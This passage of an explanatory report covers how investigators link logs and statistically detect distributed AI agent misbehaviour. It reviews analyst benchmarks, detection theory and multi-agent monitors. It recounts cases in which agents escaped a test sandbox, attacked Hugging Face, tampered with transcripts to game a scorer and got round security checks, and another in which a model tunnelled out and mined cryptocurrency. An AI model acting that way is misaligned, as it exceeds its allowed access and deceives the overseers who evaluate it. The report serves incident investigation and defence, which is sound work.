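*Let It Flow* adds that the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. That made them hard to explain from the firewall's records alone. The team read the model's logs for the episodes that coincided with the alerts and found that ROME had started the tool calls and run the code that produced the traffic. In the most striking case, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside machine reach back in. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions hadn't asked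 for either.

The contents of those calls are stronger evidence than their timing. An agent in training uses tools constantly, so many alerts would coincide with a tool-using episode even if an intruder had caused them. The paper doesn't report how many alerts there were, or how many similar episodes had no alerts, so readers can't calculate the chance of such a coincidence. But a logged command that opens a tunnel at the moment the firewall records one provides a causal link that matching timestamps alone can't.

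One set of alerts led the team to gather the logs from the whole dataset, including records that had raised no alarm, and search them for other unsafe behaviour. They sorted what they found into problems of security, control and trustworthiness. This is the developers' own account, and they had every relevant record. An investigator without the training records might still have been looking for an intruder.

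### How well AI analysts do this work

Linking records takes a lot of time, and organizations have begun giving some of the work to AI, as Hugging Face and METR did after the July 2026 intrusion. Three recent benchmarks test different parts of the job, and their scores aren't comparable.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and join records in a large database. The data were 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. The models had to answer 589 questions by writing database queries, without being told how the tables were organized. In one case GPT-4o took a user's identifier from the sign-in log, searched two email logs for a message identifier and used that to find the account's security identifier. It reached the right answer, though the reference solution needed only two steps.

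A correct answer earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer could earn partial credit for identifying intermediate evidence, with 0.4 for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.487 and o3 with 0.456. The other 15 models scored below 0.4. They included Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and open models from Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft. Models that wrote more working queries earned much higher rewards, which suggests much of the difficulty lay in understanding the database.

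The questions begin with an alert, so someone has already noticed a problem. Wu and colleagues also tried removing the alert tables, which is closer to investigating an incident that no detector flagged. GPT-4o's average reward fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when it searched the records of a single incident, and from 0.248 to 0.184 when it searched 44 days of records covering all the incidents. Even without the alert tables, the question still indicated that there was something to find.

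*SecLog-Bench*, the source of the matching problems described earlier, leaves the model little searching to do. Wang and colleagues selected, joined and condensed records into 216 sets of evidence, then asked each model whether a set showed an attack being prepared, being carried out or having succeeded, or whether there wasn't enough to tell. Each of the four answers was right for a quarter of the sets, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers also checked whether the records supported the model's reasoning.

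| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with reliable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.8% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.1% | 54.0% |

The most accurate model often reached the right answer for bad reasons. In one case Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified that an attack was being carried out, but it treated process creation as direct evidence that the attacker's commands had run, although no such commands appeared in the records. When the evidence was insufficient, every model still named a definite stage at least half the time. An investigator who relied on these models could end up with a confident account of events that the records don't support.

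The benchmark also offers some direct evidence that joining sources helps. In one example, an attacker requests a server's password file. The application log shows that the request received a normal response code, the host audit log shows a command running, and the network traffic shows password records leaving. Only the three together establish that the attack succeeded. On a subset of 96 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 10% of the time with raw host audit logs alone and 27% with raw records from all three sources. When the researchers condensed the joined records and laid out the connections between them, it was right 50% of the time. With the same condensed records in a flat list, it was right only 29% of the time, so much of the benefit came from work the researchers did before giving the records to the model.

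*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI can reconstruct a complete attack from security logs. Its 450 cases average about 531,000 characters of logs each and give no hint about the attack. The AI has to find the evidence and draw a provenance graph. The main tests ran GPT-5.6-Terra, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in each of 11 agent systems, and smaller tests used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Another language model, GLM-5.2, scored the graphs from 0 to 1 against reference graphs that human experts had reviewed.

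The best scores were 0.89 for describing individual actions, 0.65 for getting the order and causes right across an attack, and 0.61 for the detailed connections between processes, files and other objects. In one failure, an agent system drew an edge from a Python program to a command that a different program had started, then added more edges that were inconsistent with the logs. These edges are also false dependencies, but they came from the AI's interpretation rather than a limit of the records.

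The results also depended heavily on the software around the model. With OpenClaw, the personal assistant discussed earlier, running as a single agent, GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 0.60 on single-stage attacks and 0.42 on multi-stage attacks. With CyberProvenance, the same model averaged 0.87 and 0.73. CyberProvenance has several agents gather evidence, re-run the suspected attack steps on isolated machines and correct the graph when the results don't fit. Chen and colleagues designed both CyberProvenance and the benchmark, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. Re-running steps would also help less with an AI agent's own decisions, which can differ each time.

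None of the three papers tested the strongest models available in October 2026. The newest models in *ExCyTIn-Bench* date from late 2025. *CyberClear* used the most recent models of the three papers but left out the strongest of that generation. Scores on *ExCyTIn-Bench* had been rising with each new generation, so the published results probably understate how much an AI analyst could now help an investigator.

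Every case in these benchmarks contains a real or simulated attack, so even testing newer models on them wouldn't show how often an AI analyst, given only innocent records, would link them into a convincing story of wrongdoing.

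## Testing whether events that look normal one by one are abnormal together

Once an investigator has linked a set of records, they can test how unusual the events are in combination. This joint test can give a clear result even when testing each event alone finds nothing. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of records, so anyone who searches through enough of them will find unusual ones even in records of harmless activity.

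### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an investigator has linked 50 uploads to one agent and wants to know whether it has been sending out more data than it should. They score each upload by how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely ordinary uploads vary) its size is above the baseline average. An innocent agent's scores average 0. The suspect agent sends slightly too much each time, so its scores average 0.4. This excess is hard to notice in any one upload because about a third of innocent uploads score above 0.4.

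The investigator could raise an alarm whenever a single upload scores above 3. An innocent upload does so about 0.135% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm over 50 uploads is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^50 ≈ 6.5%

Each of the suspect agent's uploads has a 0.466% chance of scoring above 3. Over 50 uploads, the chance that at least one does is about 21%, so this alarm would miss the agent almost four times in five.

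Adding up the scores works much better. An innocent agent's total averages 0 with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The suspect agent's total averages 50 × 0.4 = 20, which is 2.8 standard deviations higher. If the investigator sets the alarm at a total of 10.7, innocent agents still trigger it 6.5% of the time, but the suspect agent triggers it about 91% of the time.

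This result assumes that the scores are independent, that the investigator knows the true baseline and that linkage has picked out the right 50 records. The table shows what happens to the same alarm when one of these assumptions fails.

| What is wrong | False alarms | Suspect caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 91% |
| Every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1 | 27% | 71% |
| The investigator's baseline average is 0.2 standard deviations too low | 46% | over 99% |
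| Half of the records belong to an innocent agent | 6.5% | 46% |

The scores might be correlated because a large project made all the agent's uploads bigger for a month. The investigator could raise the alarm level to bring false alarms back down to 6.5%, but would then catch the suspect only 36% of the time. An outdated baseline is also dangerous, because the test seems to work extremely well until someone tries it on innocent agents.

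The calculation also assumes that the investigator already suspects this agent. If a company ran the same test on 10,000 innocent agents, it would get about 650 false alarms. To expect only one false alarm, it would have to raise the threshold to 3.7 standard deviations, which would cut the chance of catching the suspect to 19%. With 200 uploads per agent instead of 50, that chance would rise to 97% at the same threshold.

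### When nobody knows which records matter

Now suppose the 50 uploads are scattered among a million, and the investigator can't tell which belong together. Adding up all the scores is useless because the suspect agent still adds only 20 to the total, which now has a standard deviation of 1,000. Looking for the highest score doesn't help either, since the highest of a million scores from innocent uploads is usually close to 5.

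Statisticians call this the problem of rare and weak signals. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a version with n independent scores. Either all of them are innocent, or a small fraction ε has shifted upward by μ standard deviations. They write the two quantities as

ε = n^(−β)  and  μ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β makes the shifted scores rarer, and a larger r makes the shift stronger. Whether anyone can detect the shift depends on a boundary:

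r* = β − ½, when ½ < β ≤ ¾

r* = (1 − √(1 − β))², when ¾ < β < 1

The rarer the unusual records are, the more unusual each one has to be for a test to detect them. If r is above r*, the best test makes almost no errors once n is large enough. If r is below r*, even the best test does no better than guessing without the records, because its chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to nearly 1. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), Ingster found this boundary first and Jin later found it independently.

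Applying the formula to a million records gives the following minimum shifts. They are approximate because the theory describes what happens as the number of records grows without limit.

| Shifted records in a million | β | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 3.5 |

No test could reliably detect the 50 scattered uploads unless their shift were about six times larger than 0.4. If a join key identified them, a shift of 0.4 would be enough for the 91% result. So a join supplies extra data and also tells the investigator which records to add up. The boundary applies only to records without that information.

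Donoho and Jin's own contribution was to show that one fairly simple test works everywhere above the boundary, even when the investigator doesn't know how rare or strong the signal is. They named it higher criticism, after an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught in 1976. Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

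Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many levels. At each level α, it takes the fraction of records that are significant, subtracts the fraction expected by chance and divides by the expected variation:

HC = the largest value of √n × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

At the 5% level, the psychologist's results give a value of −0.4, which means slightly fewer tests were significant than expected by chance. If 25 tests had been significant, the value would have been 3.6, and the results as a whole would have deserved attention even if no single test stood out.

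Higher criticism does better than looking at only the highest score, unless the unusual records are very rare, when the two work about equally well. To detect 500 shifted records in a million, higher criticism needs a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, while the highest score needs about 1.7. Later work extended the theory to other kinds of data. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that the result also depends to a surprising degree on how widely the unusual records vary among themselves.

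A test can show that some records are unusual without showing which ones. Donoho and Jin distinguish signals that are only strong enough to detect from signals that are also strong enough to estimate how far each record is shifted from normal. With a signal of the first kind, an investigator could be nearly certain that something was wrong among a million records and still be unable to say which ones to read.

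### Eight years of failed logins

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) tries a joint test on a real problem of this kind. SSH is a common way to log in to a computer remotely, and attackers often try to break in by guessing passwords. A server can block any machine that fails to log in too many times, so some attackers spread their guesses over hundreds of machines, each of which fails no more often than an employee who sometimes forgets a password.

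The data came from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which had about 4,000 employees and visitors. A central server collected records of nearly 13 million login attempts on 2,243 SSH servers from January 2005 to December 2012. Javed and Paxson kept only the kinds of login that an attacker could guess. They then removed 7,476 machines that were easy to catch because they had failed to log in at least 20 times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding.

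They looked for the rest in two steps. The first step counted the failures in every 100 login attempts across the whole laboratory, regardless of who was logging in. Legitimate users failed about 7 times per 100. For each batch of 100, the detector subtracted 12 from the number of failures and added the result to a running total that could never fall below zero. Normally, most batches lowered the total toward zero. During an attack the total climbed, and the detector raised an alarm when it passed 20. For example, five batches with 16, 17, 18, 17 and 17 failures would take the total to 4, 9, 15, 20 and 25.

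The second step was to work out which machines had taken part. Javed and Paxson set aside any machine that had previously logged in successfully under the same username, or under one that differed by a single character. They then looked by hand for groups of machines that had tried the same servers or usernames, since attackers who divide up a job usually have a common target. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, later proposed linking machines by the software they run, since an attacker is likely to use the same software on all of them.

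The detector flagged 99 periods as attacks, and 9 were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving over 9,000 machines. A threshold on each machine's failed attempts at each server would have missed all 35, because the attacking machines averaged only about two attempts per server per hour. Two of the campaigns broke in, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of the two break-ins.

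Javed and Paxson point out that a simpler detector could have found many of the campaigns by joining the servers' logs on the source address and counting each machine's attempts across the whole laboratory. They name three campaigns that this would have missed. In one, 1,734 machines attacked only five servers, and each machine made fewer than six attempts an hour. In another, 88 machines tried six usernames, all valid at the laboratory. Finding these three campaigns required pooling the activity of different machines before anyone knew the machines were connected.

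The study also shows that a small departure from independence can matter a lot. If login attempts failed independently 7% of the time, the number of failures per 100 would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. The model that fitted the real data had a standard deviation of 4.2, because some users fail more than others and a person who has forgotten a password will probably fail again. A correlation of about 0.02 between attempts is enough to explain the difference. Javed and Paxson therefore used a distribution that allows for extra variation, and predicted about 16 false alarms over the eight years. When they removed the attackers from the records and ran the detector, they got 12.

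Nobody had a complete list of the attacks, so Javed and Paxson couldn't measure how many the detector missed. They also designed it to ignore very slow attacks, and estimated that an attacker could make about 45 guesses a day across the laboratory without being detected. A more sensitive detector would have given the laboratory's staff more false alarms to check.

### Joint tests on AI agents

Companies that run AI models have a similar problem when someone divides a harmful job among many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rival developers who collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own models. A typical prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and seems harmless on its own. The pattern becomes clear when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

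*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes the same problem for groups of agents. One agent hands each part of a task to a different agent, so the transcripts imply the harm only when taken together. A monitor that reads each transcript separately can miss the harm, just as a monitor that reads a conversation one message at a time can. Merging the transcripts in chronological order addresses this, but a company can do so only for agents it controls.

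In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines weak evidence across accounts. They first built an attack system that split difficult cybersecurity tasks among agents, none of which knew the overall goal. An ordinary monitor, which judged one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

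Their own monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, then groups it with earlier requests that have similar content, whichever accounts they came from. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, or if a single request looks very suspicious, a language model reads the group's requests together and judges whether they belong to one harmful project. Adding up only the highest scores is a compromise between the two alarms in the upload example.

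Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. The new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary one and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew very large. This fits the theory of rare and weak signals, because a larger set of harmless records contains more that look suspicious by chance.

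These results are encouraging for investigators, but they come from simulated traffic, and the same team built both the attack and the monitor. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might change the size of the advantage. The method also depends on the parts of a harmful task resembling each other. If an AI's actions had no content in common, an investigator would need to connect them another way, such as through a shared credential or file.

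*Taxi* (2026) also offers some evidence from real deployments. It describes five problems that its developers found in production systems by grouping similar steps from many agents' runs. In one case, agents went beyond the single target a user had told them to investigate. In another, agents kept looking for a tool that wasn't installed. Each run looked fine from the outside because the agent tried something else and often finished the task. The developers could see how often the same failure occurred only by grouping the steps.

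### Coincidences that joining creates

A joint test can also make innocent people look guilty. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, in *Mining of Massive Datasets*, give an example in which the police search hotel records for criminals who meet in secret. They look for any two people who stayed at the same hotel on two different days. The example makes four assumptions:

- There are a billion people.
- Each person stays at a hotel on one day in 100, chosen at random.
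- There are 100,000 hotels, and people choose among them at random.
- The police have records for 1,000 days.

The chance that two particular people both stay at a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that they choose the same one is 100,000 times smaller, or 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹). For two given days, it is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸. That sounds too small to matter, but there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days, so the expected number of matches is

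5 × 10¹⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 250,000

Everyone in the example is innocent, but the search still flags 250,000 pairs as suspicious. If there were also 10 pairs of real criminals, only about 1 in 25,000 of the flagged pairs would be guilty.

More data can make this worse. If the police kept records for 2,000 days instead of 1,000, there would be four times as many pairs of days and about a million innocent matches. Keeping logs for longer gives investigators a better chance of finding a real pattern, but also more coincidences to sort through.

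The same arithmetic applies to comparing logs. In the earlier 20-day example, the chance of a perfect match between file access and software releases was 1 in 184,756 if the two were independent. But a company with 1,000 logs has 499,500 pairs. If each log showed activity on 10 of the 20 days, chosen at random, about 2.7 pairs would match perfectly by chance. Finding one perfect match after searching every pair would therefore be fewer than expected by chance.

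Leskovec and colleagues recommend estimating how many matches would appear in random data before searching. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost everything the search finds will be a coincidence. They call this Bonferroni's principle, after a statistical correction for multiple tests. The principle would rule out a search here for pairs of logs that match over 20 days, unless the investigator had another way to check the results.

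### Telling a real pattern from a coincidence

The hotel example is less discouraging if the police look for a rarer pattern. One of the book's exercises changes the rule from two shared days to three. The chance for any particular pair and set of days falls to 10⁻²⁷. There are about 1.7 × 10⁸ ways to choose three days from 1,000, so the expected number of innocent pairs is

5 × 10¹⁷ × 1.7 × 10⁸ × 10⁻²⁷ ≈ 0.08

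Requiring a match on a third day reduces the false matches from a quarter of a million to fewer than one, but the search then misses criminals who met only twice. Exact keys, such as file fingerprints, also reduce false matches.

Investigators can also avoid the problem by deciding what to test before they look. If an alert had pointed to the restricted folder and the release system, the investigator would be testing one pair of logs instead of 499,500, and the figure of 1 in 184,756 would not need correcting for the number of pairs tested. It helps to write down the records, the pattern and the alarm level beforehand, because investigators who have seen the data can easily persuade themselves that the striking pattern was the obvious one to look for.

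An investigator with no such lead can still search broadly by requiring stronger evidence. Under the Bonferroni correction, someone who tests 499,500 pairs and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm should accept only matches whose probability of occurring by chance is below about 1 in 10 million. A perfect match over 20 days doesn't meet that threshold, but one over 30 days, with activity on 15 of them, would, because its probability is about 1 in 155 million.

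It takes less work to search one set of records and confirm the results on another. Suppose the investigator takes every pair of logs that matched perfectly over the first 20 days and checks whether the two logs share at least 8 of 10 active days over the next 20. A coincidental match has a 1 in 87 chance of passing, so of the 2.7 matches expected by chance, about 0.03 would pass on average. This works only if the second set of records played no part in the search. If the AI acted only once, or the organization has deleted the later logs, the investigator can't confirm the pattern this way.

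The fresh records can also come from other sites. Javed and Paxson looked for the attackers they had detected in data from four other sites and found 16 of the 35 campaigns in at least one of them. Some of that data came from an attack network that Hansteen (2013), in *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned*, had tracked since late 2008. Login attempts in that data and at the Berkeley laboratory rose, fell and paused in much the same pattern, with a delay, which is good evidence that the campaign was real. A campaign that appeared at none of the other sites could still be real, since at least one clearly targeted only the laboratory.

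Confirming the pattern on fresh records rules out luck but not an innocent common cause. If file access and software releases both follow the team's work schedule, they would keep coinciding next month too. The investigator has to list the likely causes and compare records made under similar conditions, for example by looking only at days when the team was working. The investigator can also check whether the same pattern appears for agents that couldn't have done the harm. If an agent with no access to the restricted folder is also busy on release days, the schedule is the better explanation.

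Innocent causes can be hard to find because the people responsible don't always know about them. In the Berkeley data, Javed and Paxson found misconfigured scripts that repeatedly failed to log in. Some of the administrators they contacted didn't know about the automation or had forgotten it. *Taxi* gives a similar example with AI agents, where many runs failed to log in to the same outside service in almost the same way because a single credential had been revoked. Those failures could look like a coordinated attempt to get in.

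Statistical tests can show that chance is a poor explanation for a pattern, but they can't show whether the pattern is harmful or, if it is, whether it has an ordinary cause. An investigator still has to read the records to find out how one event led to the next.

### Harm that no single agent caused

An investigator may already know that a group of agents caused harm and want to know whether any one of them was responsible. Asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent doesn't help if the agents are interchangeable, because each one looks unimportant even though together they caused the harm.

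In their *HANSARD* design, Sardianos and colleagues suggest measuring such combined harm with a "synergy residual". The investigator replays the incident many times in a recorded environment, with some of the agents switched off, and counts how often the harm no longer happens. Let v(all) be the probability that switching off every agent averts the harm, and v(a) the probability that switching off only agent a does. The residual is

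ρ = (v(all) − the sum of v(a) over all agents) / v(all)

For example, suppose three agents could each have published a restricted document. Switching off all three averts the harm with probability 0.9, but switching off any one of them averts it with probability only 0.05. Then

ρ = (0.9 − 0.15) / 0.9 ≈ 0.83

A value close to 1 means that no agent was decisive alone and the combination produced the harm. If the three agents had instead worked in sequence, each relying on the step before, switching off any one might avert the harm with probability 0.9, and the residual would be (0.9 − 2.7)/0.9 = −2. Spreading an act over interchangeable agents raises the residual, so an attempt to make every agent look unimportant this way would show up in the result.

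Sardianos and colleagues divide responsibility among the agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible group. If the three agents are interchangeable, each gets a third of 0.9, or 0.3. Each would have accounted for only 0.05 alone, so the other 0.25 comes from acting with the others. The residual doesn't measure shares of responsibility, so a value of 0.83 doesn't mean that individual agents were responsible for the remaining 17%.

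An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so the investigator has to estimate each probability from many replays. Even if the investigator ran 100 replays for each of the four cases in the example, and every replay with all the agents running reproduced the harm, the residual could fall anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92 through random variation alone. A valid estimate may be impossible for a model that a provider can update without notice, and Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim in that situation.

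They also propose a warning that works before any harm occurs and without replays. The system checks the provenance graph of a pending action to see whether the action depends on several interchangeable agents, with no single agent that everything passes through. If so, the system could hold the action until a person approves it.

Nobody has yet tested either measure on incidents with a known cause, and Sardianos and colleagues say it is unclear how the residual behaves when a group is partly interchangeable and partly sequential. A high value can also have an innocent cause, because companies often run several identical agents so that work continues if one fails, and the resulting structure looks the same as one designed to spread responsibility. An investigator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as dated settings showing who created the extra agents and whether they existed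 before the incident.

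## Joining records held by different organizations

An AI that acts on several organizations' systems leaves only part of the record of its actions with each one. An investigator inside one organization can't read the others' records, so two organizations have to compare theirs, and one of them needs a reason to ask. In the well-documented July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, two companies compared records and found that AI agents were responsible.

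OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether an AI can break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents, but it could still fetch software packages from a shared server running a program called Artifactory. The agents used that server to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July some broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

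### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was probing other machines. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

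Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

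According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Responders had already joined the network alert to the agents and their messages in June, but the finding did not reach the people who could have acted on it. There is a familiar process for reporting software flaws to vendors, and OpenAI used it within a day. It had no equally clear process for reporting that agents were cooperating when they were supposed to be isolated. It has since begun writing rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour.

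### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system in which a language model separates security signals from everyday noise. The company says it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone. By then the intruder had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

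To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's investigators first sent the evidence to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. AI agents built on it went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also meant that the investigators didn't have to send stolen credentials outside the company.

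Some of the best evidence came from a third organization. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from agent logs on an outside code sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs. The sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and the agents had taken it over as a base. Its logs also showed what the agents prepared and tried from outside, which Hugging Face could not see in its own logs because those covered only what reached its systems.

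Hugging Face learned a great deal about the attack from all this. When it published its first account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion but not which model the system used.

### From 16 to 20 July

OpenAI's report makes it possible to follow how the two investigations met.

- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.
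- **19 July.** At 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package server's accounts. Staff traced them to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. Nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** Among files preserved from an account at an outside storage service, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. It also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account had appeared in its investigation.
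- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that its models were involved.

The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the report treats as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of those agents had picked up keys and code that the earlier activity left behind. If no agent had done anything conspicuous after 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to follow and might have taken much longer to find the credentials.

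The two companies matched their records on three join keys: the credentials, the storage account and the hostname.

A shared credential may be weaker evidence than it looks. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally published and others that the agents took from inside the company's systems. On 10 July, one agent found 14 of the published credentials in a single public dataset. Anyone else who found that dataset would have had all 14, so a match on two of them would be hardly stronger evidence than a match on one. A credential taken from inside would be much better evidence, because an unrelated intruder would be unlikely to have it. OpenAI doesn't specify which kind the two were, though it describes them as credentials that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking. It concludes only that the match meant both companies might be investigating the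 same incident.

The storage account has a similar weakness, because its login details had also leaked publicly. The hostname is more specific because it identifies one server at one company. But on its own, it could have meant that an outside intruder had taken over OpenAI's server and was working through it, as the agents had done with the Modal customer's sandbox. To rule that out, someone had to check what OpenAI's agents had been doing at the time.

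| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on Hugging Face's systems? | Detailed evidence from its own logs and the sandbox's | The agents' commands, results and messages about it |
| Which stolen credentials mattered? | Which ones it had seen an intruder take | Which ones its agents had stored |
| Which models were responsible? | Unknown | Identifiable from the transcripts |
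| Why did they do it? | Little evidence | Described in the agents' reasoning text |

Hugging Face therefore couldn't have identified the models without OpenAI. OpenAI already had a running account of the break-in in the transcripts and message board, and might have found it days earlier by searching for Hugging Face's name. But it was running tens of thousands of agents and had no particular reason to do that search until 20 July. Hugging Face's reply showed OpenAI which records to read and confirmed that the agents had done what they described.

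### What it took to check the account

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits, examining the agents' behaviour in the roughly 1,300 transcripts and in their messages to one another. METR estimates that the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided as free credits. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of it was spent on analysing the messages. By the last visit, the investigators could process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times their original limit.

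An outside investigator who receives records from a company also has to find out what is missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this collection by joining it to the message board. Each message should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so they drew 100 messages at random and looked for those transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the authors of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and found a quarter of the authors.

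The first collection left out most of the agents' activity in the attack, although it had looked useful. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first collection. When the investigators repeated their test on the combined collection, they found the likely author of 99 messages out of 100 and the exact action that posted 93 of them. METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. One miss in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 5%, so the evidence supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%".

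The test starts from messages, so it can't reveal a hidden AI that attacked Hugging Face without posting any. The second search also selected agents by their use of the board, so an agent that worked alone would have entered the collection only if it matched one of the signs used to choose the first 285 transcripts.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for each action, so the investigators had to align the clocks. They found places where an agent had learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in the long stretches without any.

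The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for altered transcripts found 96 cases but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board, and an earlier search for deception had found no tampering of this kind. METR says it can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled it. A second model from another company would have been a useful check.

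OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, one of which it had added. The inquiry did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, the quality of its response, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version of the report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but having the investigators' word is better than having only OpenAI's.

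### A test of joining, with noisy agents

The agents' behavior looked abnormal even within a single company's records. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents set off alerts at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July and brought down a server that their own work depended on. They also reused the same storage account and credentials, which gave the two companies identifiers to match.

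They also weren't trying very hard to escape a human investigator. They hid some of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they tampered with transcripts to fool an automated scorer. They also worked around automated security checks that blocked their next step, and a few gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files. METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. METR cautions that its searches could have missed stronger examples.

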